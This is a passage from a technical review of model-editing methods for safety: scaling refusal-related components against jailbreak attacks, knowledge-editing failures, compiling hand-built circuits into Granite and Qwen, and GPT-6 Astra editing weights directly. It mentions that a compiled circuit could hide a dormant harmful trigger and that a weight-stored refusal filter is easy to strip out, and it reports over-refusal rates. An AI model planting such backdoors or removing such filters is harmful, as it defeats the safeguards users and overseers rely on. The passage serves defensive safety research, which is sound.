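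Chu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.7 points on four standard benchmarks, but the scores in their table give an average loss of 2.0. Qwen2.5 lost 4.1 points. The edit also made every model worse at predicting ordinary text, and LLaMA-2 worsened by far the most. On 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, average over-refusal rose from 34% to 41%. Mistral's rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%, although Chu and colleagues call the changes marginal. LLaMA-2's rate fell from 69.4% to 64.2%.

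Scaling did better than steering in a comparison on three models under GCG attacks. The average safety rate was 98% with scaling, 83% with steering (adding a refusal vector to the residual stream), and 62% with no defence.

### How a third component can undo the gain

The best combination varies by model. The table gives safety rates (%) under ADV-LLM, a stronger attack in which a language model learns to write the added text.

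| Components scaled | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Detection heads | 37 | 79 | 26 | 17 | 4 | 50 |
| Refusal heads | 54 | 57 | 16 | 26 | 4 | 15 |
| Safety neurons | 23 | 44 | 12 | 44 | 41 | 42 |
| Detection and refusal heads | 89 | 92 | 48 | 41 | 12 | 19 |
| All three | 27 | 99 | 68 | 71 | 43 | 29 |

On LLaMA-3, scaling both kinds of head raised the safety rate from 14% to 89%, but also scaling the safety neurons lowered it to 27%. Scaling the neurons alone raised the rate to 23%, so they are not harmful in themselves. On a second set of harmful requests, adding the neurons to the heads cut the rate from 98% to 49%, below the unedited model's 63%. Combining components also hurt Qwen3, where scaling the detection heads alone gave a rate of 50% and scaling the refusal heads as well reduced it to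 19%.

Chu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but one likely cause is that the components work in sequence. If a signal passes through the detection heads, then the safety neurons, then the refusal heads, and each stage responds in proportion to its input, the three multipliers combine to 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. Rescaling the residual stream then weakens everything else in it. In the earlier example, with a refusal signal of 3 and other information of length 4, later components receive the other information at 4/5 = 0.8. If the refusal signal grows sixfold to 18, they receive it at about 0.22. Later layers may need that information to produce sensible text, including a sensible refusal.

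The results of stronger scaling fit this account. When Chu and colleagues multiplied LLaMA-3's safety neurons by 2.5 instead of 1.5, while still doubling both kinds of head, the model's safety rate under GCG fell from 98% to 9%. Raising the multiplier on Qwen3's detection heads from 2 to 3 cut its score on a general knowledge test from 70.3% to 43.5%.

LLaMA-3 was also the outlier in the patching experiment, which may be related. The effect of each part alone does not predict the effect of a combination, as was also true of the blocks of layers that Zong and colleagues transplanted. Each new model needs its own search, and because the search picks the best of many settings, its results will tend to overstate how well the chosen setting works on new attacks.

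### Whether knowing the location helps

Both methods assume that the components responsible for a behaviour are the best ones to edit. Hase and colleagues questioned this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that the layer where a fact appeared to be stored was a poor guide to which layer to edit when changing it.

Conversely, a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour was originally located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. In its example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as aligning the full model.

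Two studies from 2026 compared chosen and random weights more directly. Neither tested safety, and both used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to a weight matrix. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, trained a model on five subjects in turn, allowing only 10% of the entries in B to change. They chose these entries either by the size of their gradients or at random. The model's error on earlier subjects rose by an average of 0.449 with the gradient-chosen entries and 0.294 with the random ones, and the random entries did better in all seven runs. The gradient-chosen entries fitted each new subject slightly better, but in a safety edit the extra damage to earlier subjects would be an off-target effect. A separate comparison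 of accuracy was inconclusive.

*Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) found that the effect of weight placement depends on the kind of training. When Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on example answers, placing the trainable weights at random gave an average score of 71.1%, and placing them by gradient scores gave 71.4% or 71.5%, depending on the scoring rule. Placement mattered much more in reinforcement learning, which rewards answers the model writes itself. A smaller Qwen model started at 9.5% on school mathematics problems. Training 10,000 randomly placed weights left it at 9.8%, while training 10,000 well-placed ones raised it to 64.2%, slightly more than training the whole adapter.

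This happens because updates add up differently in the two kinds of training. In fine-tuning on examples, the gradient points in much the same direction at every step, so almost any weight makes steady progress. In reinforcement learning, successive gradients are nearly unrelated. A hundred one-unit steps in the same direction move a weight 100 units, but a hundred in random directions move it only about 10. Reinforcement learning pushes only a few weights consistently, and a random selection misses most of them. The gap was much smaller in models that had already been trained to follow instructions.

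C-Δθ fine-tunes on example answers, the case in which Sehanobish and Lovering found that location matters least. Its results fit that finding on Gemma, but less well on Llama. Location may also matter little for a method in *SafeSeek*, where Yu and colleagues fine-tune only the weights of the safety circuit they located. But it may still matter for safety edits, because no one has yet tried C-Δθ with a random mask of the same size, tuned to the same over-refusal rate.

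Location should matter more for scaling, because no training follows that could adapt badly chosen components to the task. But Chu and colleagues did not report the effect of scaling up random components, a control that would take little compute.

Regardless of these results, a mask lets anyone with both versions of the model check that no weight outside the mask has changed. But confining the edit to certain weights does not limit which behaviors it affects, as the crime edit's influence on legal requests shows.

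### Lessons from editing facts

Researchers have edited facts in language models for longer than they have edited refusal, and with far more edits per model. ROME changes one fact at a time by rewriting part of a single MLP layer, while MEMIT changes many facts at once by spreading the edits over several layers.

Edits that work individually can ruin a model when they accumulate. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports that after 25 successive ROME edits, two models scored zero both for keeping the edits and for leaving other facts unchanged. MEMIT did not fail this way in the same test on one of the models, but *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) lists scores of zero for both ROME and MEMIT after 4,000 successive edits.

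The damage can also be very uneven. In *Moir* (2026), OLMo-2-7B scored 64.2% on school mathematics after 1,000 MEMIT edits and 0.9% after 5,000, while its score on a common-sense test fell only from 80.1% to 67.7%. A developer who ran only the common-sense test would have missed the collapse in mathematics. Measures of general fluency can also mislead. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that MEMIT edits hardly changed how well a model predicted ordinary text, even though they shifted its output distribution. Pruning weights with a learned mask often brought back the original answers, so the edits had suppressed the old facts without erasing them.

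How well an edit appears to work also depends on how researchers score it. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that multiple-choice questions appeared to favour MEMIT, while methods that put the new fact in the prompt did better when the model had to write text and the number of edits was small. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) re-tested nine methods and argues that much of their reported success is illusory. Scores for safety edits can also depend on the judge. On the same sample of answers from Chu and colleagues' edited models, a human annotator rated 94% safe, while their main automated judge rated 78% safe.

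A developer maintaining a safety policy would also need to make a new edit for each new rule or correction. Kasliwal and colleagues merged edits for up to three categories. When they combined the sexual and health edits on Gemma-3-4B, refusals of sexual requests fell from 88.2% to 82.2% and refusals of health requests from 53.0% to 39.6%, while over-refusal fell from about 6% to 1.6%. They interpret this as better selectivity, but weakening both edits would also have lowered all three rates.

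## Compiling a new circuit into a pretrained model

Strengthening an existing circuit doesn't help when the model has never learned the rule, such as an exception for authorised users. An engineer can instead calculate the weights of a new circuit, called a compiled circuit, from a formula or program and add them to the model without training.

### From logic to weights

Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, builds the standard logic gates from ReLU neurons. For inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas are:

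| Gate | Formula |
|---|---|
| NOT x | ReLU(1 − x) |
| x AND y | ReLU(x + y − 1) |
| x NOR y (neither) | ReLU(1 − x − y) |
| x OR y | ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)) |

The refusal rule in the running example is "x AND NOT a". Replacing y with 1 − a in the AND formula gives ReLU(x + (1 − a) − 1), which simplifies to ReLU(x − a).

More complicated rules need more layers. Suppose a policy covers two categories of request, each with its own authorisation. One layer computes c₁ = ReLU(x₁ − a₁) and c₂ = ReLU(x₂ − a₂), the next computes n = ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂), and a third computes ReLU(1 − n), which is 1 if either category requires refusal. Three layers are enough for any rule over yes-or-no conditions, because the first layer can have one neuron for each combination that requires refusal. But there can be a huge number of combinations. A rule that refuses when an odd number of 20 conditions hold would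 need 524,288 neurons in the first layer, though few real policies have this form.

These gates combine values at a single token position. In 2021, researchers proposed RASP, a programming language for writing programs that also compare and move tokens. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), RASP's basic operations act on whole sequences and correspond to the components of a transformer. *TracrBench* (2024) gives sorting as an example. For each number in the sequence 5, 2, 9, the program counts how many of the others are smaller, which gives 1, 0 and 2. Each count is that number's position in the sorted sequence, so each position copies the number whose count matches its own index, producing 2, 5, 9.

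In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a small transformer. They built it for interpretability research. Since the program behind a compiled model is known, researchers can check whether their tools recover it. *Tracr* (2023) acknowledges that compiled models differ from real ones. The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and the paper predicts that "we will likely never compile full-fledged language models".

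Tracr's output cannot go directly into a pretrained model. Sah points out that RASP and Tracr assume that neurons have biases (constants such as the −1 in the AND gate), that signals keep their size from layer to layer, and that each token carries a label for its position. Most current language models break all three assumptions, and they have no unused dimensions for the program's variables.

### Training a model to imitate a compiled program

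In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) avoided these problems by training the program into the model. They compiled three programs with Tracr, then fine-tuned GPT-2-large so that part of its residual stream would match the compiled program's residual stream at each layer. They also trained it on examples of the task, and on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. To make the model rely on the injected variables, they swapped the rest of its residual stream with that of another example during training.

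The model scored 99.9% at recognising balanced brackets, 95.0% at addition and 99.2% at counting letters. Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on all three, so the case for injection depends on how well it handles inputs unlike the training data. On sequences three times as long, the bracket model scored 98.5%, against 88.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. But on four-digit sums, the addition model scored 0.9%, below fine-tuning's 6.6%, and on longer sequences the counting model scored 2.8%. Some of the tests went beyond what the compiled programs could handle. Still, Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model does not represent the program's variables on inputs far from its training data, and that a fully injected algorithm should work on all inputs.

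### Signals of unknown size

Sah calculated every weight instead, and inserted circuits for arithmetic and logic into IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. The biggest obstacle was normalisation, the rescaling of the residual stream described earlier, which multiplies every entry by

λ = 1 / √(average of the squared entries)

so the size of any one signal depends on everything else in the stream. Sah reports that λ varies more than 250-fold. In the running example, the neuron receives λx and λa where the engineer intended x and a, and computes

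ReLU(λx − λa) = λ × ReLU(x − a) = λg

Suppose λ ranges from 0.02 to 5. With c = 10, the neuron's push towards refusal on an unauthorised request then ranges from 0.2 to 50. If the rest of the model contributes s = −4, the model answers the request when λ is small. When λ is 5, the push on a harmless question with g = 0.1 is 5, so the model refuses it. No choice of c fixes both errors, because the first requires a larger c and the second a smaller one.

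The neurons in current models make this worse. Each one takes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through SiLU (a smooth version of ReLU), and multiplies the result by the other. Both sums scale with λ, so the output scales roughly with λ², and a 250-fold range in λ becomes a range of more than 60,000-fold in the output.

Sah proves that a single layer of such neurons, without biases, cannot act as a gate for every λ. The layer's output is at most a constant times λ², so it approaches 0 as λ does, whereas a gate has to output 1 whenever its condition holds. If λ has a known minimum, the proof does not rule out a single layer, but the weights would have to grow in proportion to 1/λ².

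Sah's remedy uses two layers and a reference signal r₀, a constant carried in a dimension of its own at every token. Normalisation multiplies r₀ by the same λ as x, so the ratio λx/λr₀ equals x/r₀ for any λ. Neurons cannot divide directly, but a group of them can do so approximately:

x/r₀ ≈ (12 × 0.55/π²) × sum over k of SiLU(−αₖλr₀) × (−αₖλx), where αₖ = e^(0.55k)

Each neuron's weights are about 1.73 times as large as the previous one's, and each neuron responds most strongly to a different signal size. When λ rises, the response shifts towards the neurons with smaller weights, but the total stays the same. The table shows each neuron's contribution when x and r₀ are both 1.

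| Neuron's weight αₖ | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All below 0.3 | 0.017 | 0.128 |
| 0.33 | 0.031 | 0.180 |
| 0.58 | 0.080 | 0.302 |
| 1.00 | 0.180 | 0.285 |
| 1.73 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| 3.00 | 0.285 | 0.007 |
| 5.21 | 0.099 | 0.000 |
| 9.03 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Covering a 250-fold range of λ takes about ten more neurons than covering a single value, because 1.73 to the tenth power is about 250.

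To make a gate, the first layer compares x with a threshold and outputs a number p. With Sah's settings, p is at least four million times larger when x is clearly above the threshold than when it is clearly below. The second layer divides p by itself using a group of neurons like the one above. The result is 1 if p is large and close to 0 if p is tiny, because a tiny p falls below the range the group covers.

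When Sah replaced these groups with ordinary gates tuned to a typical λ, accuracy on an arithmetic test fell from 96.7% to 8.3% in Granite and from 99.7% to 20.0% in Qwen.

### Thresholds without biases

ReLU(x − a) needs no bias, but adding a threshold of 0.3 to ignore weak signals requires one. Even if the model had biases, a fixed one would fail here because, with λ = 0.2, a full-strength signal arrives as 0.2, and subtracting 0.3 would make the ReLU output zero.

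The reference signal solves this too. If r₀ = 1, subtracting 0.3 × λr₀ gives

ReLU(λx − λa − 0.3λr₀) = λ × ReLU(x − a − 0.3)

so the threshold shrinks and grows with the signal. Any gate that needs a constant can get it this way, including the AND gate.

### Making room for the circuit

Both models have residual streams of 2,560 dimensions, and ordinary text uses all of them to some extent. Sah proves that clearing any set of dimensions therefore discards information. In one test, Sah cleared the directions Granite used least and put the arithmetic circuit there. The circuit got 97.5% of answers correct, but the change ruined the rest of the model. Granite's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 14 to 1,743. Clearing 48 dimensions, without any training to repair the damage, changed the model's predictions at least 43 times as much as adding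 over a thousand new dimensions.

So Sah widened the stream from d to d + K dimensions, adding 1,140 to Granite and 2,555 to Qwen. The original weights neither read from the new dimensions nor write to them, which avoids most of the interference described earlier. But the old and new dimensions still share a normalisation step. The average of the squared entries now runs over d + K entries, and the new ones are nearly zero, so the average falls and the model scales its original signals up too far. To compensate, Sah multiplies the normalisation weights for the original dimensions by

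√(d/(d + K))

This factor is √(2,560/3,700), or about 0.83, for Granite and about 0.71 for Qwen. Without it, perplexity on a set of test documents rose from 42 to 82 in Granite and from 30 to 276 in Qwen.

The compensation is exact only when the circuit's own signals are zero. If their squared length is 1% of the original stream's, the original signals shrink by up to 0.5%. So the circuit can slightly affect the rest of the model, even though no weight connects them.

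Qwen also uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them as outputs, so the marks the circuit uses to recognise digit tokens would change those tokens' scores. To prevent this, Sah stores each mark twice and multiplies the copies by 255 and −255 before scoring. The copies cancel unless the circuit has written an answer there.

The widened Granite has 7.2 billion parameters when stored as ordinary matrices, up from 3.7 billion, although almost all the new ones are zero. Running the circuit separately from the original weights reduces memory use from 13.6 to 7.9 gibibytes, compared with 6.8 for the unmodified model.

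### Moving signals between tokens

To add two numbers, the circuit has to bring digits from several tokens to one position, which Granite does with attention heads. The model rotates the vectors that heads compare by an angle that depends on position, so a head's score for a token depends on how far back the token is. Many of these rotations are very slow, which helps with long texts but makes nearby distances hard to tell apart. A head built in the usual way to look three tokens back would give other distances at least 61% of the full score, so it would copy a blend of several digits.

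Sah gave some of the rotating components negative weights. A token at the right distance then scores 1, and one at any other distance up to 1,024 tokens scores −0.355 or less. Tokens that carry no signal for the circuit score 0. If no relevant token is at the right distance, the head therefore attends to the tokens that score 0 and copies nothing.

Each token's signal also arrives multiplied by that token's own λ, which is unknown. The head therefore copies the reference signal along with the token's signal, and the receiving layer divides the token's signal by the reference to cancel λ.

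Three-quarters of Qwen's layers replace attention with a running memory that each token updates. Sah set these layers to erase the memory at every token and used their short-range connections to pass signals one to three tokens forward. Chaining several of these steps carries a signal up to nine tokens forward.

### What the circuits can do

Sah's logic circuit evaluates formulas such as "True OR NOT False AND True =", which contain three True or False values and optional NOTs and follow the usual order of operations. Sah tested all 576 such formulas in three prompt formats, for a total of 1,728 cases. The table gives percentages before and after insertion. Its last four rows are for the arithmetic circuit, which is separate from the logic circuit.

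| Test | Granite before | Granite after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean formulas correct (1,728) | 13.3 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic answers correct, up to six digits (1,200) | 15.7 | 97.1 | 47.3 | 99.5 |
| Reasoning and knowledge questions correct (4,392) | 56.5 | 56.9 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmful requests refused (40) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless requests answered (40) | 77.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

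Qwen scores 0% on formulas because it starts to explain before it answers, which the strict scoring marks as wrong. The 100% scores are strong evidence because the test covered every formula the circuit accepts in those formats.

Sah also fine-tuned both models on 12,800 arithmetic examples, and they reached only 42% and 62%. The training ran for just 400 steps, so it is a weak test of what fine-tuning can do.

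The comparison of reasoning and knowledge is more careful, because Sah fixed the questions and the acceptable losses before running it. But the insertion changed the models slightly. When the models continued 80 ordinary prompts for 48 tokens, only half of Granite's continuations and 78% of Qwen's were identical before and after the insertion. The results on harmful requests show that an added circuit can leave existing refusals intact, though 40 requests is too few to detect a small change.

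The circuits must also stay inactive when the input doesn't call for arithmetic or logic. Neither model's circuits activated on any of 11,134 inputs outside their scope, which included news, medical abstracts, computer code and near misses such as sums with decimals. A test of this size cannot by itself rule out a false activation rate of about 1 in 3,700. The design is a better reason for confidence, because it makes the gates output exactly zero when the pattern is absent. An attacker could use this property to hide a harmful circuit that stays dormant until a chosen input appears.

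The arithmetic circuit relies on guards that Sah wrote for particular patterns to stay inactive on out-of-scope inputs. Without them, it activated on 27% of these inputs in Granite and 36% in Qwen. An earlier version also activated on all 50 test inputs with a dollar sign on only the first number, such as "$12 + 5 =", until Sah added a guard for that case.

### How the circuits fail

The circuits fail when a model's architecture differs from what their design assumes. In Google's Gemma 4, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse attention keys and values computed by earlier layers. Sah's logic circuit relied on writing its own keys and values, which the model overwrote when Sah placed the circuit in those layers. Accuracy was 48%, and the circuit activated on 30 of 60 out-of-scope inputs. Moving it to the first 19 layers and adjusting for Gemma's extra normalisation steps brought accuracy to 100% on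 64 test formulas. Sah has not yet made the full arithmetic circuit work in Gemma 4.

They also depend on how the model divides text into tokens. In "888+-25=", the tokenizer merges the plus and minus signs into a single token, which the circuit does not recognise. The circuit then abstains, and the original model answers alone.

A circuit can compute a correct result and the model can still give a wrong answer. Granite's tokenizer usually stores up to three digits in one token, but an early version of the circuit wrote its results one digit at a time. On 60 school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 68% to 37%, even though the circuit's sums were right in 18 of the 19 problems that the model had solved before but now got wrong. In one case, the circuit wrote 1245 and the model then treated it as 1.2.4.5. When Sah changed the circuit to write numbers in Granite's usual chunks, accuracy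 rose to 70%.

The model can also make a correct answer wrong after the circuit has finished. Sah examined seven wrong answers from Qwen and found that the circuit had computed the correct result each time. In one case, the circuit wrote −83758 and switched off, and the model then added a zero. This did not happen when the sum appeared inside a sentence, where the next token was naturally a word or a punctuation mark. A few of Granite's errors came instead from rounding inside the circuit and disappeared at higher numerical precision.

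### The limit of fixed depth

A transformer applies each of its layers once per token, so a circuit has to fit within the model's layers. Sah's six-digit arithmetic circuit spans all 40 layers of Granite. An automatically compiled version needs 39 layers whether the numbers have four, six or eight digits, because it handles longer numbers by adding width. But Sah projects that 18-digit arithmetic would take 44 layers.

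A better algorithm can reduce the number of layers needed. Long division, one digit at a time, would take about 40 layers. Sah designed an eight-layer version that estimates the reciprocal of the divisor, refines the estimate once and corrects the result. In a high-precision simulation, it was exact on all 10,000 random pairs of six-digit numbers. However, no algorithm can fit an unbounded loop into a fixed number of layers, because the number of steps depends on the input.

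One way around this is to run the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) showed that a transformer with hand-set weights can act as a simple computer if its output is fed back in as input. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) presents an eight-layer version that executes one instruction of a compiled C program on each pass.

Another way is to write intermediate results as tokens. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes a transformer from the company Percepta whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that other programs can be translated into. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, and attention heads retrieve stored values by looking back at earlier ones. To find the value stored at index i, a head compares the vector (i, 1) with a vector (2j, −j²) for each stored index j. Their dot product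 is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is largest when j = i, so the head picks out the right entry. The system runs for millions of steps and can solve hard Sudoku puzzles, but it is a small dedicated network of seven layers, not a general language model.

Other developers have put a processor of this kind inside a general model. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) estimate in *LM2* that one called QwenPU needs about 25,000 tokens to produce one character of a story.

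The logic of a safety rule rarely needs so many steps. Each of Sah's gates takes two layers, so if the signal x is ready by layer 16 of Qwen 3.5's 32, the remaining layers can fit eight gates in a row. The rule with two categories of request needs three. Fixed depth matters more when a rule depends on what something would do. To decide whether a program would delete a user's files, the circuit might have to simulate the program, which can take more steps than any model has layers.

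### What carries over to safety

Sah's circuits recognise fixed patterns of tokens, so they are exact about syntax but not meaning. Sah did not compile a rule about harmful content. Matching fixed patterns is enough to enforce the rule against outputting a certain password, but it can only partly enforce the rule about drug doses. With a limit of 500 milligrams, a circuit could catch "600 mg" but would miss "just over half a gram".

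The authorisation signal a also suits this method, because the server can always place its reserved token at the same distance from the position where the gate reads it. The gate is simpler than the formulas that Sah's logic circuit evaluates without error.

Supplying x is harder, because it requires a learned detector, and the circuit would need new weights to read the signal from the model's original dimensions. Sah's circuits have no such weights. The gate's guarantee also applies only when its input is clearly above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.2, the guarantee doesn't cover values between 0.3 and 0.7, and unfamiliar wordings are likely to produce values in that range.

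An engineer could compile the detector too. Chawla and Dhiman trained a small story generator whose neurons are either on or off and whose calculations use only small whole numbers. They then calculated equivalent weights and placed them in 40 new layers in front of the 24 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. In their tests, the compiled generator produced exactly the same characters as the standalone one. A classifier for exploit requests, trained under the same restrictions, could probably be added the same way, but the compiled copy would reproduce the classifier's mistakes. The restrictions may also make a classifier less accurate. The generator predicted text less well than a small conventional model, at 1.145 bits per character against 0.894. Chawla and Dhiman also relied on the original model to judge whether a user wanted a story, which depends on the meaning of the request.

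Sah's circuits have an advantage over a neuron that writes along a refusal direction. They add directly to the scores of output tokens after the last layer, so no later layer can erase their effect. In the Qwen failures and the similar one in Granite, the circuit raised the score of each correct token by at least 66, which multiplies that token's odds by more than 10²⁸. A compiled gate this strong could make the model begin with "I can't help with that" whatever a jailbreak did to the rest of the network, as long as x still encoded the request. But the model might then continue with "but here is how it works", just as Qwen added a zero to a correct answer. To prevent this, the circuit would have to write the whole refusal and end the answer itself.

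Such a circuit would amount to a filter stored in the weights. Keeping it separate from the rest of the model protects the model's other abilities but would also make the circuit easy to remove, since deleting the added dimensions and undoing the compensation factor restores the original model.

Abstaining is also riskier for a safety circuit than for the arithmetic circuit. When the arithmetic circuit does not recognise an expression, the user gets the original model's answer, which is no worse than before. If a refusal circuit does not recognise a harmful request, the original model may answer it. An engineer could reverse the default, so that the circuit refuses unless it recognises a request as permitted. That might work for a model that accepts a few fixed commands, but it would make a general assistant refuse almost everything.

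## Letting a language model write the weights

Sah's circuits took many derivations and repairs, and an engineer would have to redo part of that work for each new architecture. A language model might do some of this work instead. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), published as a post by a group at MIT on 2 November, describes a general-purpose model that reads a network's weights and writes new values to meet a goal stated in words. This method, called weight-space programming, uses no gradient training.

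### What GPT-6 Astra did, and with what help

Takehi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on networks of very different sizes, with widely varying levels of help.

| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | The weights as text | 4 of 4 correct |
| Repair a car controller that always failed | 172,000 | The weights as text and a recording of one failure | 0 of 256 attempts succeeded before, 1,024 of 1,024 after |
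| Write networks that play three simple video games | 20,486 | The games' rules and code | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Tell a sycophantic copy of Gemma 3 from a normal one | 270 million | Python, without running the model | Failed in all four attempts |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 0.8 billion | Python and 50 batched runs of the model | 7.9% to 48.1% on the MATH-500 test |
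| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Python and 50 batched runs of the model | 6.8% to at most 7.7% |

Astra's strongest game result was in Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into bricks. Its network scored 517, while a network that Takehi and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps scored 25. In the other two games, the networks trained for 500 million steps scored higher, by 89 to 53 and 55 to 53.

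Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that the post presents different techniques as one. The networks on which Astra worked from raw numbers alone had at most 172,000 weights. Astra used Python in every experiment on a language model, and with Qwen it could also run the model to see what its edits did. Success on the small networks is therefore poor evidence that Astra can understand a language model's weights by looking at them.

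The Qwen result also comes from a single attempt. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra made one attempt at each run limit, and that it reached only 14.1% with 25 runs instead of 50. Nobody knows how much a second attempt would differ. Maier also credits Takehi and colleagues with releasing complete logs, which let outsiders work out exactly what the edit does.

### How the Qwen edit works

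Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of space. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, gives the clearest account of what Astra did about it:

1. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version of the same reasoning that loops.
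2. It ran the model on all eight and averaged the residual stream at one layer, separately for the looping and the productive texts. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the loop direction u.
3. In layers 15 and 19, it picked the 64 neurons that wrote most strongly along u when the text was looping.
4. It changed each of those neurons' output vectors w as follows:

new w = w − 6(u·w)u

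A neuron that wrote 0.2 along the loop direction now writes 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0, so it pushes the model away from looping whenever it is active. The rest of its output stays the same. Each output vector has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

After the edit, 33% of answers hit the limit. Scores on a test of instruction-following also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%. The choice of direction mattered in Astra's own trials on practice problems, where removing u from every neuron in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while an edit along a random direction raised it to only 12.5%.

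The edit raised Qwen's mathematics score by reducing the looping that hid an ability the model already had. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with its long "thinking" mode off, the default setting. Gemma 3 270M rarely loops, so there was little looping to remove and its score hardly moved. C-Δθ had a similar limit, since it worked well on categories of request that a model could already recognise and poorly on others.

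Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt also helped by mentioning looping as a possible problem, though it didn't include a fix. They show that the edit is equivalent to activation steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the model's current activations. They found that Astra's own contribution, building the direction from short invented texts, was substantially more effective than using Qwen's real answers.

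### The same repair without a language model

Astra took 15 minutes to find the loop direction and about 8 hours to decide which neurons to change and by how much. Barry noticed that the second part is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve directly.

At each token, an edit of this form adds (v·h)u to the residual stream, where h lists the activations of the layer's neurons and v holds one number for each neuron. Barry labelled tokens from Qwen's own answers as looping or productive, then looked for the v with the smallest total size, the sum of |vⱼ|, such that

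- v·h ≤ −δ at every looping token, so the edit pushes hard enough away from looping, and
- |v·h| ≤ ε at every productive token, so the edit does almost nothing there.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations (2, 1) at a looping token and (0, 1) at a productive one, and let δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The smallest solution is v = (−0.5, 0), which gives −1 at the looping token and 0 at the productive one. The second entry of v is zero because the second neuron is just as active when the model is reasoning well. In the real model, no v meets every condition, so Barry's program allows violations but penalizes them.

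Each solution took about a minute. Barry then kept only eight neurons per layer and compared the results on fresh problems:

| Version | MATH-500 (%) | School mathematics (%) | Instruction-following (%) | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
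| Linear program with a direction found automatically | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

The linear program made the same repair by changing one eighth as many weights. In the last row, even the direction came from a simple repetition detector, and the result was a few points worse. Astra's remaining contribution to that version was the choice of layers 15 and 19.

In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) extends the argument to other tasks, using four closed-form calculations that need only ordinary runs of the model. The calculations scored 0.373 on one benchmark's reasoning-loop repairs, compared with 0.284 for Claude Opus 5.5. On a second benchmark they scored 81.1, compared with 75.7 for GPT-6.1 Sol, though they scored lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on one group of tasks.

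The most useful comparison for an engineer comes from Yao's test of language models that were given the calculations as tools. Kimi-K3.1 scored 10.3 when it wrote its own editing scripts, 29.9 with standard linear algebra tools and 65.7 with Yao's tools. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.4, 0.7 and 39.6 in the same three conditions. Much of the models' difficulty was evidently with the numerical work, which a fixed procedure does better. Yao still sees a role for a language model in planning, particularly for constructing a circuit when there are no examples of the right internal signals.

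### Reading weights and guessing from experience

To edit an existing circuit from its weights, a language model has to identify what those weights compute. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute, repeated the game-naming test. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly every time, but both fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models do get some information from the weights.

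But in these games the first layer is close to a picture, because the network's inputs are the squares of a ten-by-ten board, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) showed that three lines of Python turn the first layer into a heatmap from which a person could recognise most of the games. Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three new games. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The player has to stand there and choose the action "do nothing".

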